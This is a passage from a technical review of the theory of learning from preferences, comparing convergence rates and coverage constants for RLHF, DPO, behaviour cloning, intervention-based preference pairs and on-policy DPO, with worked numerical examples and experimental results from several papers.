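*Beyond RLHF* proves 1/n bounds for two further methods, both of which first fit a reward model from a class 𝓡. In preference distillation, the policy learns to reproduce the reward model's preference probabilities on pairs of responses. In the reverse KL method, which is RLHF with the added entropy term, the policy generates its own responses and the reward model scores them. Write C_Π and C_𝓡 for the coverage constants of the policy class and of the policies that the reward models define. The bounds, without constants that depend on R, are:

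| Method | Bound on forward KL from q |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no reward model | C_Π ln(\|Π\|/δ) / (γ²n) |
| Preference distillation | C_Π ln(\|Π\|/δ) / (γ²n) |
| Reverse KL | ln(\|Π\|/δ) / n + C_𝓡 ln(\|𝓡\|/δ) / (γ²n) |

In the last row, coverage multiplies only the reward-model term. If γ = 1, both coverage constants are 50, ln(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and ln(|𝓡|/δ) is 10, then the first two bounds are 50,000/n and the third is 1,500/n. Distillation can improve on its bound if the second-stage responses come from a reference policy closer to the expert, because that policy's coverage constant then multiplies the policy term.

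The bounds do not establish the paper's claim to be the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO, because a smaller upper bound for one method does not show that the other has a larger error. RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward class being much simpler than the policy class. The paper supports this assumption by noting that developers often build a reward model by adding a small network to a frozen language model. But InstructGPT's developers could train the whole reward model, and if ln(|𝓡|/δ) is also 1,000 in the example, the third bound becomes 51,000/n. The proof also assumes that policy training finds an exact minimum, where the policy matches the reward model's distribution on every training prompt, which reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee.

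Its summarisation results only partly fit the ordering. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, win rates were 59.0% for maximum likelihood, 83.9% for preference distillation and 84.0% for reverse KL. The bounds do not predict such a large advantage for distillation over maximum likelihood. However, the distillation runs sampled new responses from the current policy, which the main distillation theorem does not cover. The two reward-model methods also trained for about two and a half days on four GPUs, compared with about six hours for maximum likelihood, so the extra computation could account for some of the difference.

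### Why ordinary RLHF misses this target

A short formula shows why no choice of β lets ordinary RLHF reach q. With a perfect reward model, the reward is γ log q plus a constant, and the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(y \mid x)^{\gamma/\beta}$$

When β = γ, this is q multiplied by the reference policy. A smaller β weakens the reference policy's influence but also raises q to a higher power, so in general no value of β gives q itself.

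*Beyond RLHF* found that RLHF's distance from q levelled off above zero in a simulation with ten prompts, ten possible responses per prompt, and γ = 0.5. For each prompt, the simulation drew ten log-scores for q and ten for the reference policy from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, then converted them into probabilities. The value of n ranged from 32 to 65,536.

The formula above predicts how close RLHF can get to q. With these settings, the forward KL between q and the untrained reference policy averages about 0.009. With unlimited data, RLHF does best at β = 0.5, where it reduces the divergence only by half, to about 0.0045. The simulated distributions are all close to uniform, and people's preferences between two typical responses would split about 52% to 48%, so the quadratic approximation is nearly exact. Language models can differ far more in the probabilities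 they give to a response, so the simulation confirms the logic of the theorem but does not test it under realistic conditions.

### Why reward falls short at the slower rate

Older theory mostly took the policy that maximises reward as its target. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, such as the outputs of a pretrained model's last hidden layer. Under this assumption, n comparisons determine the weights to within an error of order √(d/n) in the directions in which the compared responses differ.

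Accurate weights in those directions don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1. The estimated reward can be far too high for a response that the data barely cover. A pessimistic method scores each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the data. Its shortfall is at most of order √(d/n) times a coverage factor, and no method has a better worst-case rate. When labellers rank several responses and developers split the rankings into pairs, n in the corresponding bound is still the number of rankings, not pairs.

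The worst case is a pair of responses whose rewards differ by a gap Δ that is just too small to detect. With n labels for the pair, random error in the estimated gap is about 2/√n, so it takes about 4/Δ² labels before the error is as small as the gap. Until then, training can easily pick the wrong response and lose Δ. Since the largest undetectable gap is proportional to 1/√n, so is the loss. (In one fixed problem with a clear winner and good coverage, the loss would eventually fall much faster.)

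A KL penalty changes how much the mistake costs. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses a probability of one half, and training estimates the gap as −Δ when it is really Δ. The shortfall on the penalised objective, β KL(π_n‖π*), then works out as

$$\Delta \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}\right)$$

This is close to Δ when the gap is much larger than β, and close to Δ²/(2β) when it is much smaller.

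| Gap Δ | Labels needed to detect it | Loss with no penalty | Loss with β = 0.1 | Loss with β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 4 million | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.00046 |

Each row has 100 times as many labels as the one above. Without a penalty, the loss falls tenfold from each row to the next, which is the 1/√n rate. With β = 0.1, it falls about a hundredfold, which is the 1/n rate. With β = 0.001, it falls tenfold from the first row to the second. The 1/n rate begins to appear only in the third row, where the gap has become as small as β.

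The penalty helps because it makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the expert policy splits its probability almost evenly between them, and a small error in the estimated gap between the rewards changes that split only slightly. The penalised objective is also curved near its maximum, so a small departure from the best policy lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the departure. Without the penalty, the objective lacks this curvature, and a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another.

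### The slow rate returns when the penalty is weak

Results from 2026 establish when each rate applies. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied a problem with S prompts and A possible responses to each, where the learner must estimate every reward separately. Let M be the largest ratio between the regularised optimum's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee on the penalised objective is

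$$\frac{SAM}{\beta n} \;\text{ when } n \ge \frac{SAM}{\beta^2}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAM}{n}} \;\text{ when } n \le \frac{SAM}{\beta^2}$$

A pessimistic method achieves both rates. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses per prompt and M = 2, the fast rate begins at about 20,000 data points when β = 1 and about 2 million when β = 0.1. At the changeover, the shortfall is about equal to β, as in the table above. Dividing the shortfall by β gives the reverse KL from the regularised optimum, so the bound on this KL in the fast regime is SAM/(β²n). If M stays the same, cutting β by a factor of ten therefore multiplies this bound by 100.

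Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found the same two regimes in problems where the learner takes a sequence of actions. In one set of simulations, with four values of β and 100 to 30 million samples per action, the worst-case shortfall fell first as 1/√n and then as 1/n. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve, whose leading constant was set to 1.

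The fast rate is also possible with forward KL as the penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved the first 1/n upper bounds for that case, where earlier analysis had given only 1/√n. The paper also found that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

Part of the gain comes from an easier target. A strong penalty (large β) keeps the expert close to the reference policy, and Liu shows that the reference policy's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/β even before training. A developer who cares only about reward, and uses the penalty as an aid, has to lower β to reach a smaller error. Liu points out that this returns the problem to the slow regime.

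None of these three papers proves its bounds for comparisons. The two on bandits assume the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response, and in Liu's problems the learner knows the rewards but is uncertain about what happens after each action.

| Source | Data | What the bound limits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond RLHF* | Comparisons | Forward KL from q | 1/n |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Comparisons | Forward KL from the loss minimiser | n^(−1/4), or 1/√n if ε falls as 1/n |
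| Zhu and colleagues | Comparisons | Reward shortfall | 1/√n |
| Ji and colleagues | Observed rewards | Shortfall with a reverse KL penalty | 1/n, or 1/√n if β is small |
| Zhao and colleagues | Observed rewards | Shortfall with a forward KL penalty | 1/n, or 1/√n if β is small |
| Liu | Known rewards, observed transitions | Shortfall with a reverse KL penalty | 1/n, or 1/√n if β is small |

Using comparisons instead of observed rewards probably affects the constants more than the rates, at least when rewards vary little. The information that one label gives about a reward gap equals the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 for equal rewards and 0.197 for a gap of 1. Two noisy scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, would give 0.5. For gaps of 1 or less, a comparison therefore gives about 40–50% as much information as a pair of scores. For a gap of 5, it would give about one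 seventy-fifth as much. Ji and colleagues also list a 2025 bound for comparisons by Wu and others, which falls as 1/n but contains a factor of e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues proved matching lower bounds for observed rewards, but these don't show whether learning from comparisons requires such a large factor.

### What the constants rule out

The 1/n theorem can't predict a language model's actual error because the bound's numerator is far too large. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 89 billion. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound would guarantee a forward KL of 0.1 only after about 890 billion comparisons, while InstructGPT's reward model had at most about 1.2 million.

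Developers often freeze the original model and train a small adapter. This shrinks the policy class, but an adapter with 10 million parameters still has a log class size of about 111 million. A guarantee of 0.1 KL from 100,000 comparisons would require about 900 trainable parameters or fewer. The linear theory of Zhu and colleagues gives more moderate numbers, since √(d/n) is about 0.2 with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. But the theory assumes that the pretrained features can already express the true reward.

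The constant A is a further obstacle. The proof gives its full expression, which together with the factor 1/γ² comes to about 160,000 when R = 1 and γ = 0.5. Setting R = 1 means that no response can be more than 7.4 times as likely as another response to the same prompt, which is unrealistic for text. Raising R to 10 brings the total to about 2 × 10^44. *Beyond RLHF* leaves tightening this exponential dependence on R to future work, and suggests that starting from a good reference policy could reduce it.

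These figures don't show that preference optimisation needs billions of comparisons, because the log class size counts every possible setting of the parameters, including the vast majority that produce gibberish and that training from a good reference policy would never reach. The actual error can be calculated directly in a small enough problem, such as the simulation above, which has 90 free parameters, nine for each prompt. If the sampled responses are roughly uniform, standard large-sample theory puts the forward KL of plain maximum likelihood at about 360/n. The labels are so noisy that maximum likelihood would need about 40,000 comparisons to get as close to q as the untrained reference policy is. Nobody knows what number should replace 360 for a language model.

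According to the theorem, doubling n should eventually halve the KL divergence from the expert if the model, the sampling policy and the mix of prompts stay the same. Moving to a larger model as the dataset grows also increases |Π|, so the bound falls more slowly than 1/n. If Π does not contain the expert, the divergence can level off above zero. The theorem does not give the value of n at which the 1/n decline begins, so measurements at realistic dataset sizes could show a different slope without contradicting it.

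## Preference pairs built from an expert's own behaviour

Sometimes the expert is a real person or system whose behaviour developers can record. A human driver can take the wheel when a driving program makes a mistake, and a strong language model can answer the same prompts as a weaker one. Developers can mark the expert's response as preferred and the learner's as rejected, without asking anyone to compare the two. The expert policy is whatever rule produces the recorded behaviour, so its definition doesn't depend on a reward or on β.

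### Labels that need no labeller

An early example for language models is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025), SPIN raises the likelihood of expert demonstrations (recorded examples of the expert's behaviour) relative to the model's own samples. Because the model can generate any number of samples to pair with each demonstration, 1,000 demonstrations can yield 1,000 pairs or 100,000.

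DPO has a simple target on such pairs. Suppose the preferred response comes from the expert policy π_E and the rejected one from the reference policy. If a pair contains responses a and b, the odds that a is the expert's are π_E(a)π_ref(b) to π_E(b)π_ref(a). The labels therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with log(π_E/π_ref) as the reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the regularised optimum gives

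$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, this is the expert policy. At a smaller β, the resulting policy overshoots the expert. In the dinner example, if the expert suggests curry 57% of the time, the policy at β = 0.5 would suggest it 76% of the time.

Extra pairs made from the same demonstrations contain no new information about the expert. If 57 of 100 demonstrations suggest curry, training on unlimited pairs at β = 1 leads to a policy that suggests curry 57% of the time, the same policy that ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations would produce. This equivalence assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact minimum. Neither is true in practice, so the pairs can still help a limited model make better use of its demonstrations.

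### How fast imitation approaches the expert

Researchers in robotics call fine-tuning on demonstrations behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, which is also how language models learn from text. Their result bounds the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over possible trajectories of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities. A trajectory is one complete episode, such as a drive or a whole written answer. With n demonstrated trajectories and a finite class Π that contains the expert, the distance satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

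$$D_H^2(\pi_n, \pi_E) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound has the same 1/n rate as the theorem for comparisons in *Beyond RLHF*, but without its coverage constant or its exponential dependence on the range of rewards. Coverage isn't a problem because the expert supplies all the data. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.002, which limits total variation to about 0.045.

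The shortfall in reward depends on whether the expert acts at random. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, Foster and colleagues bound the shortfall by 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward. A wrong candidate that differs from this expert on 1% of trajectories has only a 5% chance of matching all of 300 demonstrations, and a single mismatch rules it out. An expert that makes random choices is harder to identify, because one action can't rule out a candidate that chooses the same actions at slightly different rates. The shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even one that consults the expert during training.

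In the small simulation from *Beyond RLHF*, where γ = 0.5, one demonstration is worth roughly eight comparisons. Standard large-sample theory puts the forward KL after n demonstrations at the number of free parameters divided by 2n, which is 45/n in this simulation, compared with 360/n for n comparisons. At γ = 1, a demonstration would be worth about two comparisons. With the ratio at eight, a developer who can buy comparisons for less than an eighth of the price of demonstrations would still do better with comparisons. The ratio comes from nearly uniform distributions and could be quite different for text.

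### Extending one correction into several pairs

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) increases the number of pairs by extending each correction into the near future. The main test uses a driving simulator. The learner proposes an action, a program predicts where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps (one second), and a human sees the predicted path. If the path leads to a crash, the human takes over for those ten steps.

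At each step of human control, the program records the human's action and the action the learner would have taken, then predicts the next L states the car would reach under the learner's action. It marks the human's action as preferred in the current state and in all L predicted states. With L = 4, each step gives five pairs, so 2,900 steps give about 14,500. The human never judges the predicted states separately, so some of these labels could be wrong. For example, a hard left turn that avoids a parked car now might be too sharp half a second later.

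Training combines ordinary cloning of the human's actions with a preference loss. The preference loss is the one that *Beyond RLHF* uses for maximum likelihood, with no reference policy, and with β in place of γ. The paper bounds the difference between the expected total reward of the human, V_human, and that of the learner:

$$V_{\text{human}} - V_{\text{learner}} \le \frac{U}{1-\lambda}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon + 4(\beta M + \ln 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta M^2}{8}} + 2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

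U is the most that one choice of action can change the human's future reward, and λ discounts later rewards. M limits how much the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state can differ.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of a longer horizon L |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The learner's preference loss minus the human's on the same pairs | Not specified by the theorem |
| δ_dist | The shift between the states the learner visits and the states in the pairs | Falls, because the pairs include more of the states the learner is heading for |
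| δ_pref | Wrongly labelled pairs, where the recorded action differs from what the human would do in the predicted state | Rises, because the action becomes out of date |
| βM²/8 | The error from treating the logistic loss as a straight line | None |

The last term remains even when the other three are zero. A smaller β would shrink it but increase the contributions of ε and δ_pref, because the formula divides both by β. The paper's shorter statement of the theorem omits the last term.

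The constants are also large. The experiments used β = 0.1. If no action is more than 148 times as likely as another in the same state, then M = 5 and the bound multiplies δ_pref by about 24. The square root represents a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when δ_pref is above about 3%.

The number of pairs does not appear in the bound and can affect it only through the measured errors. In the simulator, a state consists of 259 real numbers, and the total variation distance between a finite set of such states and a continuous distribution is 1 however large the set is. Taken literally, the bound therefore gives no guarantee for the driving task. It is more useful for explaining the trade-off in choosing L.

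Cai and colleagues found such a trade-off when they varied the horizon L. Success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and declined beyond that, even though longer horizons gave more pairs per correction. They did not measure δ_dist and δ_pref separately, so the experiment supports the overall explanation but does not confirm how each error changes.

The experiments compared the method with cloning and with proxy value propagation (PVP), an earlier way of learning from interventions. Brackets in the table show how many steps the expert controlled. A trained neural network replaced the human expert in three of the four tests.

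| Task and expert | Expert's success | Cloning | PVP | Predictive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, human | 95% | 0% (20,000) | 46% (4,900) | 76% (2,900) |
| Driving, neural network | 83% | 12% (20,000) | 56% (2,500) | 80% (1,200) |
| Table wiping, neural network | 84% | 11% (10,000) | 58% (2,300) | 80% (200) |
| Nut assembly, neural network | 60% | 2% (100,000) | 35% (49,000) | 51% (48,000) |

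These results appear to conflict with the theory, because Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training cannot improve on cloning in general. However, their theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert, and it counts trajectories rather than steps. The 20,000 driving steps make up far fewer than 20,000 trajectories. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem in which interaction helps enormously, because the expert's opening move follows a complicated pattern but a bad opening is easy to correct. An interactive learner can skip the pattern and learn the correction, whereas a cloner has to learn the pattern first. Driving might be similar, since there are many ways to enter a bend but only a few sensible ways to recover from drifting off the road.

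In the driving experiments with a neural expert, cloning from fixed demonstrations reached 12%. Cloning from interventions reached 42% with a tenth as much expert data, and adding the preference pairs raised this to 81% in the same series of tests. As a rough estimate, collecting data where the learner makes mistakes accounts for a good part of the improvement, and the pairs account for at least as much. All the tests were in simulation, and only five people took part as human experts.

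### Ranking the learner's own samples

Tian and Goel use demonstrations to rank their model's own outputs. The model, trained to imitate recorded traffic, simulates up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds. For each recorded scene, they generate 64 simulations and rank them by distance from the recording, based on collisions, clearance from other road users, distance from the road's edge, speed and control effort. The 16 closest simulations become preferred responses and the 16 farthest become rejected ones, which gives 16 comparisons per scene.

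Building preference pairs from an expert's own behaviour is attractive mainly because it saves people time on labelling. In a small study, people took 42 seconds on average to rank a pair of simulations with 80 road users. Tian and Goel estimate that labelling their whole dataset by hand would take one person about 633 days.

The evaluation comes closer than most to measuring distance from an expert. Its realism score reflects how likely the recorded traffic is under the distribution of 32 simulations from the model. Like forward KL, it therefore penalises a model that rarely produces what the expert did. However, the score covers grouped features of the traffic, so two different policies could get the same score.

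Realism rose from 0.721 for the reference policy to 0.739 with 16 comparisons per scene. It fell below the reference policy's score with an average of 0.5 comparisons per scene, so a small amount of preference data was worse than none.

Tian and Goel attribute the loss to overoptimisation, in which the model fits too closely to the incomplete picture of realistic traffic that a few comparisons provide. As evidence, they tracked the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies. With little data, the policy became less realistic as it moved away from the reference. With more data, the same amount of movement gave better results, though moving far enough still reduced realism.

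Repetition could also explain part of the loss. In the paper's comparisons of methods, every model trained for 200,000 steps. If the scaling runs did too, the model trained on each preference pair in the smallest dataset 32 times as often as on each pair in the largest. Training on the small dataset for fewer steps would show whether the loss came from having too few pairs or from repeating them.

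Additional comparisons on the same scenes helped here, unlike the extra pairs in the Tulu 3 language model experiments. One possible reason is that the 16 comparisons can use 32 different simulations, so each can supply an independent reward gap, whereas Tulu 3 had only four responses per prompt.

The gain is small, and the paper reports no error bars. Most of it came from the score for staying on the road, which rose from 0.815 to 0.867. The same table lists identical component scores for Trajeglish, a competing model, but an overall realism score of 0.721, so one of the two rows probably contains an error.

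Ranking samples by closeness can also make a policy favour the expert's most common choice more than the expert does. Suppose drivers at a junction turn left 60% of the time, and the reference policy does the same. In each scene, the closest simulations turn the same way as the recorded driver and the farthest turn the other way, so left is preferred in 60% of the pairs. If the model can't tell the scenes apart, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds of 1.5 by another 1.5, and the trained policy turns left 69% of the time. Pairs that compare the expert's own behaviour with the learner's don't have this problem, because when the learner already matches the expert, left and right are preferred equally often.

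In the experiment, though, treating the demonstrations as preferred and all the model's samples as rejected gave a realism score of only 0.720, slightly below the reference policy. Imitation training had already made the demonstrations far more likely than the samples. The extra training made the demonstrations more likely still, but hardly changed which of the model's own samples were more likely than others. Tian and Goel also trained a separate classifier to tell recordings from simulations, and found that it relied heavily on how smooth the paths were. It gave a jerky but human-like simulation a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth one in which vehicles got stuck an 88% chance. So this small model, with a million parameters, learned less about realistic traffic from the pairs with the better theoretical target.

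### Larger datasets allow bolder updates

If a policy trained on few comparisons does worse by moving far from its starting point, the right amount of movement should depend on the number of comparisons. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) test this in *PAWS* with simulated robots and datasets of 50 and 500 comparisons. Each comparison is between two short segments of robot behaviour, drawn from segments produced by four policies of varying skill. The most skilled policy serves as the expert, and the preferred segment is the one whose actions the expert would have been more likely to take.

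PAWS first learns a score A for each segment from these labels, then imitates all the segments with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\beta}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A small β concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring segments, and a large β keeps the policy close to the original data. The effective sample size, n_eff, measures how many segments effectively contribute. It is 100 if 100 segments have equal weight, but falls to about 33 if ten of them each have ten times the weight of each of the other 90. Developers choose n_eff, and the method finds the β that produces it.

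Taranovic and colleagues tried values of n_eff from 5% to 50% of the data on three tasks. With 500 comparisons, 10% (50 effective samples) worked best. With 50 comparisons, the best share was considerably larger, since 10% would be only five effective samples, too few to learn a policy from. The paper suggests that the absolute number of effective samples may be a better guide than the percentage. The best regularisation strength, measured by β, falls as n grows, as *Beyond RLHF* says it should.

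The main experiments kept n_eff at 10% for both dataset sizes. Across ten manipulation tasks, the two versions of PAWS succeeded about 51% of the time with 50 comparisons and 78% with 500. Behaviour cloning improved only from 46% to 57%. Contrastive preference learning, which like DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, rose from 43% to 68%, overtaking behaviour cloning. These figures are peak success rates during training, so for all methods they are somewhat higher than the rates at a fixed stopping point would be.

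The trained policy could succeed without closely resembling the expert. Taranovic and colleagues also measured how well its ranking of segments correlated with the expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With 500 comparisons, the correlation was 0.22. A version that weighted individual actions instead of whole segments had a correlation of 0.05 and succeeded on 63–67% of attempts.

### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

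An action can be useful in a preference pair even if it isn't good enough to imitate, because it only has to be better than the alternative. In the driving experiments, an outdated correction may be the wrong action to copy but still be better than driving into a parked car. When Cai and colleagues trained the learner to imitate the human's actions in the predicted states, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 42% when they left those states out. When they used the same actions as the preferred halves of pairs, it succeeded 81% of the time.

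The rejected half of each pair matters because it identifies the learner's own mistakes. Replacing the learner's actions in the pairs with random ones cut success to 38%. In the traffic experiment, fine-tuning only on the simulations closest to the recordings, with no rejected examples, raised realism only to 0.723. It also made simulations far from the recordings more likely, perhaps because the same model had produced both kinds and they had much in common.

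However, a comparison doesn't establish that either action is good. If all 64 traffic simulations of a scene are poor, ranking them won't show the model what good traffic looks like. Training can also satisfy a comparison by lowering the probability of both actions, as long as the rejected action's probability falls further. When Cai and colleagues removed the cloning loss and trained on pairs alone, the success rate fell to 4%, even though the expert had to control 5,800 of the 10,000 steps.

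The form of the loss makes this problem worse. If the human and the learner choose actions independently in each state, the policy that minimises the preference loss without a reference policy is proportional to (π_human/π_learner)^(1/β). Once the learner matches the human, that policy is uniform over all actions, so training on pairs alone would move a perfect imitator away from the expert. The cloning loss counteracts this, and a reference policy can too. Replacing the preference loss with DPO's, using a reference policy cloned from 10,000 expert demonstrations, gave almost the same success rate, 80%. IPO, whose squared loss did better than DPO's in the summarisation test by Agarwal and colleagues, reached only 35%.

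## Coverage: how the source of the responses changes the data needed

A policy learns little from comparisons about responses that the sampling policy rarely produces. Suppose the sampling policy gives the best answer to a prompt once in 1,000 draws. A dataset of 500 pairs on that prompt contains 1,000 draws, and the chance that none is the best answer is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A 95% chance of including the best answer at least once requires about 1,500 pairs. Those pairs would contain it only about three times on average, and each appearance usually gets one noisy label.

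Coverage is how much the learner can learn from the sampling policy's responses about those the expert policy would give. The constant C in the earlier bounds measures coverage, starting at 1 when it is perfect and increasing as it gets worse.

### Three versions of the coverage constant

The strictest version is the largest density ratio, the most that the expert's probability for any response exceeds the sampling policy's. A weaker version averages this ratio over the expert's responses:

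$$C_{\max} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The averaged version puts little weight on responses that the expert rarely gives. If the expert gave the one-in-1,000 answer only 1% of the time and otherwise matched the sampling policy's proportions, the largest ratio would be 10, but the average would be only 1.08.

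A third version compares features of responses instead of whole responses. It is the smallest C for which every weighted sum of the features varies at most C times as much among the expert's responses as among the sampled ones. Suppose answers differ only in whether they are correct and whether they are concise. The sampling policy's answers are correct 3.2% of the time and, independently, concise 3.2% of the time, so about 1 in 1,000 is both. The expert's answers are correct 90% of the time, concise 90% of the time, and both 81% of the time.

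| Version | Constant in the example |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 810 |
| Average density ratio | 657 |
| Feature-based | 2.9 |

The feature-based constant is much smaller because 500 pairs contain about 32 correct answers and 32 concise ones, even if no answer is both. If reward is a bonus for correctness plus a bonus for concision, the learner can infer that a correct, concise answer is best without seeing one. This inference fails if the true reward depends on something the features leave out.

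### What poor coverage costs with fixed data

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Juno Kim and colleagues, uses the feature-based version. In its main analysis, each policy is the reference policy with its probabilities multiplied by e^(θ·φ) and rescaled to sum to 1, where φ is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d weights. The expert is the regularised optimum. The distance between two policies is the distance between their weights, and C(r) is the worst coverage of the expert by any policy within distance r of the expert.

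The coverage constant C(r) can grow exponentially with r. Lowering the log-score of a response by r divides its probability by up to e^r, so a policy at distance 5 can make one of the expert's ordinary responses about 150 times rarer, and a policy at distance 10 about 22,000 times rarer. C(r) is at most e^(2r), and it can be far smaller with helpful features. The expert's weights are proportional to 1/β, where β is the regularisation strength, so halving β doubles the expert's distance from the reference policy and can square the coverage constant.

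With fixed data, no method can avoid this cost in the worst case. If the reference policy supplies n pairs and the expert can be up to distance R away, then for any learning method there is some expert whose average forward KL, KL(expert‖trained), is at least of order

$$\min\left(\frac{C(R)}{n},\; \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

The first term falls at the same 1/n rate as the upper bound in *Beyond RLHF*, so poor coverage doesn't change the rate, but it can make the multiplier very large. If a different model supplied the responses, that model's coverage replaces the reference policy's.

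The proof uses a prompt with one common response and d rare ones that share a small probability ε. Each possible expert is nearly uniform over all the responses, but its log-scores are higher by a small amount τ for half the rare ones and lower by τ for the other half. The number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with d, so identifying the right one takes information proportional to d.

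A pair is informative only if it includes a rare response, which happens with probability about 2ε, and even then its label is nearly random because τ is small. The n pairs therefore provide information of order at most nετ². When that is well below d, any method picks the wrong pattern at least half the time, which results in a KL divergence of order τ². Setting nετ² equal to d gives a divergence of order d/(εn), which is C(R)/n in this construction. With ten rare responses that each appear once in 1,000 draws, the bound is of order 1,000/n once n exceeds about 100,000.

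### How on-policy rounds improve coverage

On-policy DPO can escape most of this cost. In each round, DPO fits a new policy to a fresh batch of n labelled pairs from the current one, still using the original reference policy in the loss. If the policy before the round is within distance r of the expert, then with high probability the new one is within distance r′, where

$$r'^2 = \xi\, C(r)$$

and ξ is proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithm. A closer policy has better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table follows four rounds from a distance of 3, taking C(r) = e^(2r) and a batch size that makes ξ = 0.0025.

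| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

By the same formula, using all four batches at once on responses from the original policy would reduce the distance only to 0.50. Reaching 0.053 that way would take about 360 batches. The guarantee holds only if each batch exceeds a threshold size. It fails with one sixteenth as many pairs per round, because the formula then gives a distance of 4.0 after the first round, which is larger than the starting distance.

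More rounds cannot remove ordinary sampling error. In the table, a fifth round would barely change the distance because coverage is already close to perfect, so only a larger batch would help. Kim and colleagues summarise the total number of comparisons in their introduction as C(R) ln(1/ε), where ε is now the target distance between the weights. Their full result adds the term R²/ε², so the total still grows as a power of 1/ε when ε is small. The next table ignores constants and takes R = 5 and C(R) = 10,000.

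| Target distance ε | Fixed data: C(R)/ε² | On-policy: larger of R²/ε² and C(R) ln(R/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 25 million |

From the second row to the third, both totals grow a hundredfold. On-policy data helps because the coverage constant no longer multiplies 1/ε². Since the squared distance bounds KL in both directions, on-policy DPO still has a 1/n rate for KL, but without the large multiplier.

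The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge labels according to their true preferences.
- The features are known and the model can represent the expert.
- The expert's own responses vary in every feature direction. If they hardly vary in one, the threshold rises.
- C(r) grows in a regular way as r increases.
- β is about 1/R, which amounts to bounded rewards. Otherwise the required batch grows by a factor of e^(4βR).

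If C(r) also grows faster than r², equal batches waste data. The best schedule starts with a large batch while coverage is poor, continues with rapidly shrinking batches, and ends with a large batch for precision.

### A design that needs only two rounds

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to remove the coverage constant. Before training, the developer computes a fixed distribution over prompts and responses from the features alone. For each prompt, the developer sets the response probabilities to minimize the largest uncertainty in any response's reward. The developer then applies the same principle to choose how often each prompt appears. This is a form of optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics.

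In both rounds, half the pairs come from this fixed distribution and half from the current policy. In the first round, the fixed half ensures that no response's estimated reward is badly wrong, so the resulting policy covers the expert well. That policy's own responses then make the reward estimates more precise in the second round. Each round needs about dR²/ε² comparisons, where ε measures the errors in reward, divided by β, on the responses the expert would give.

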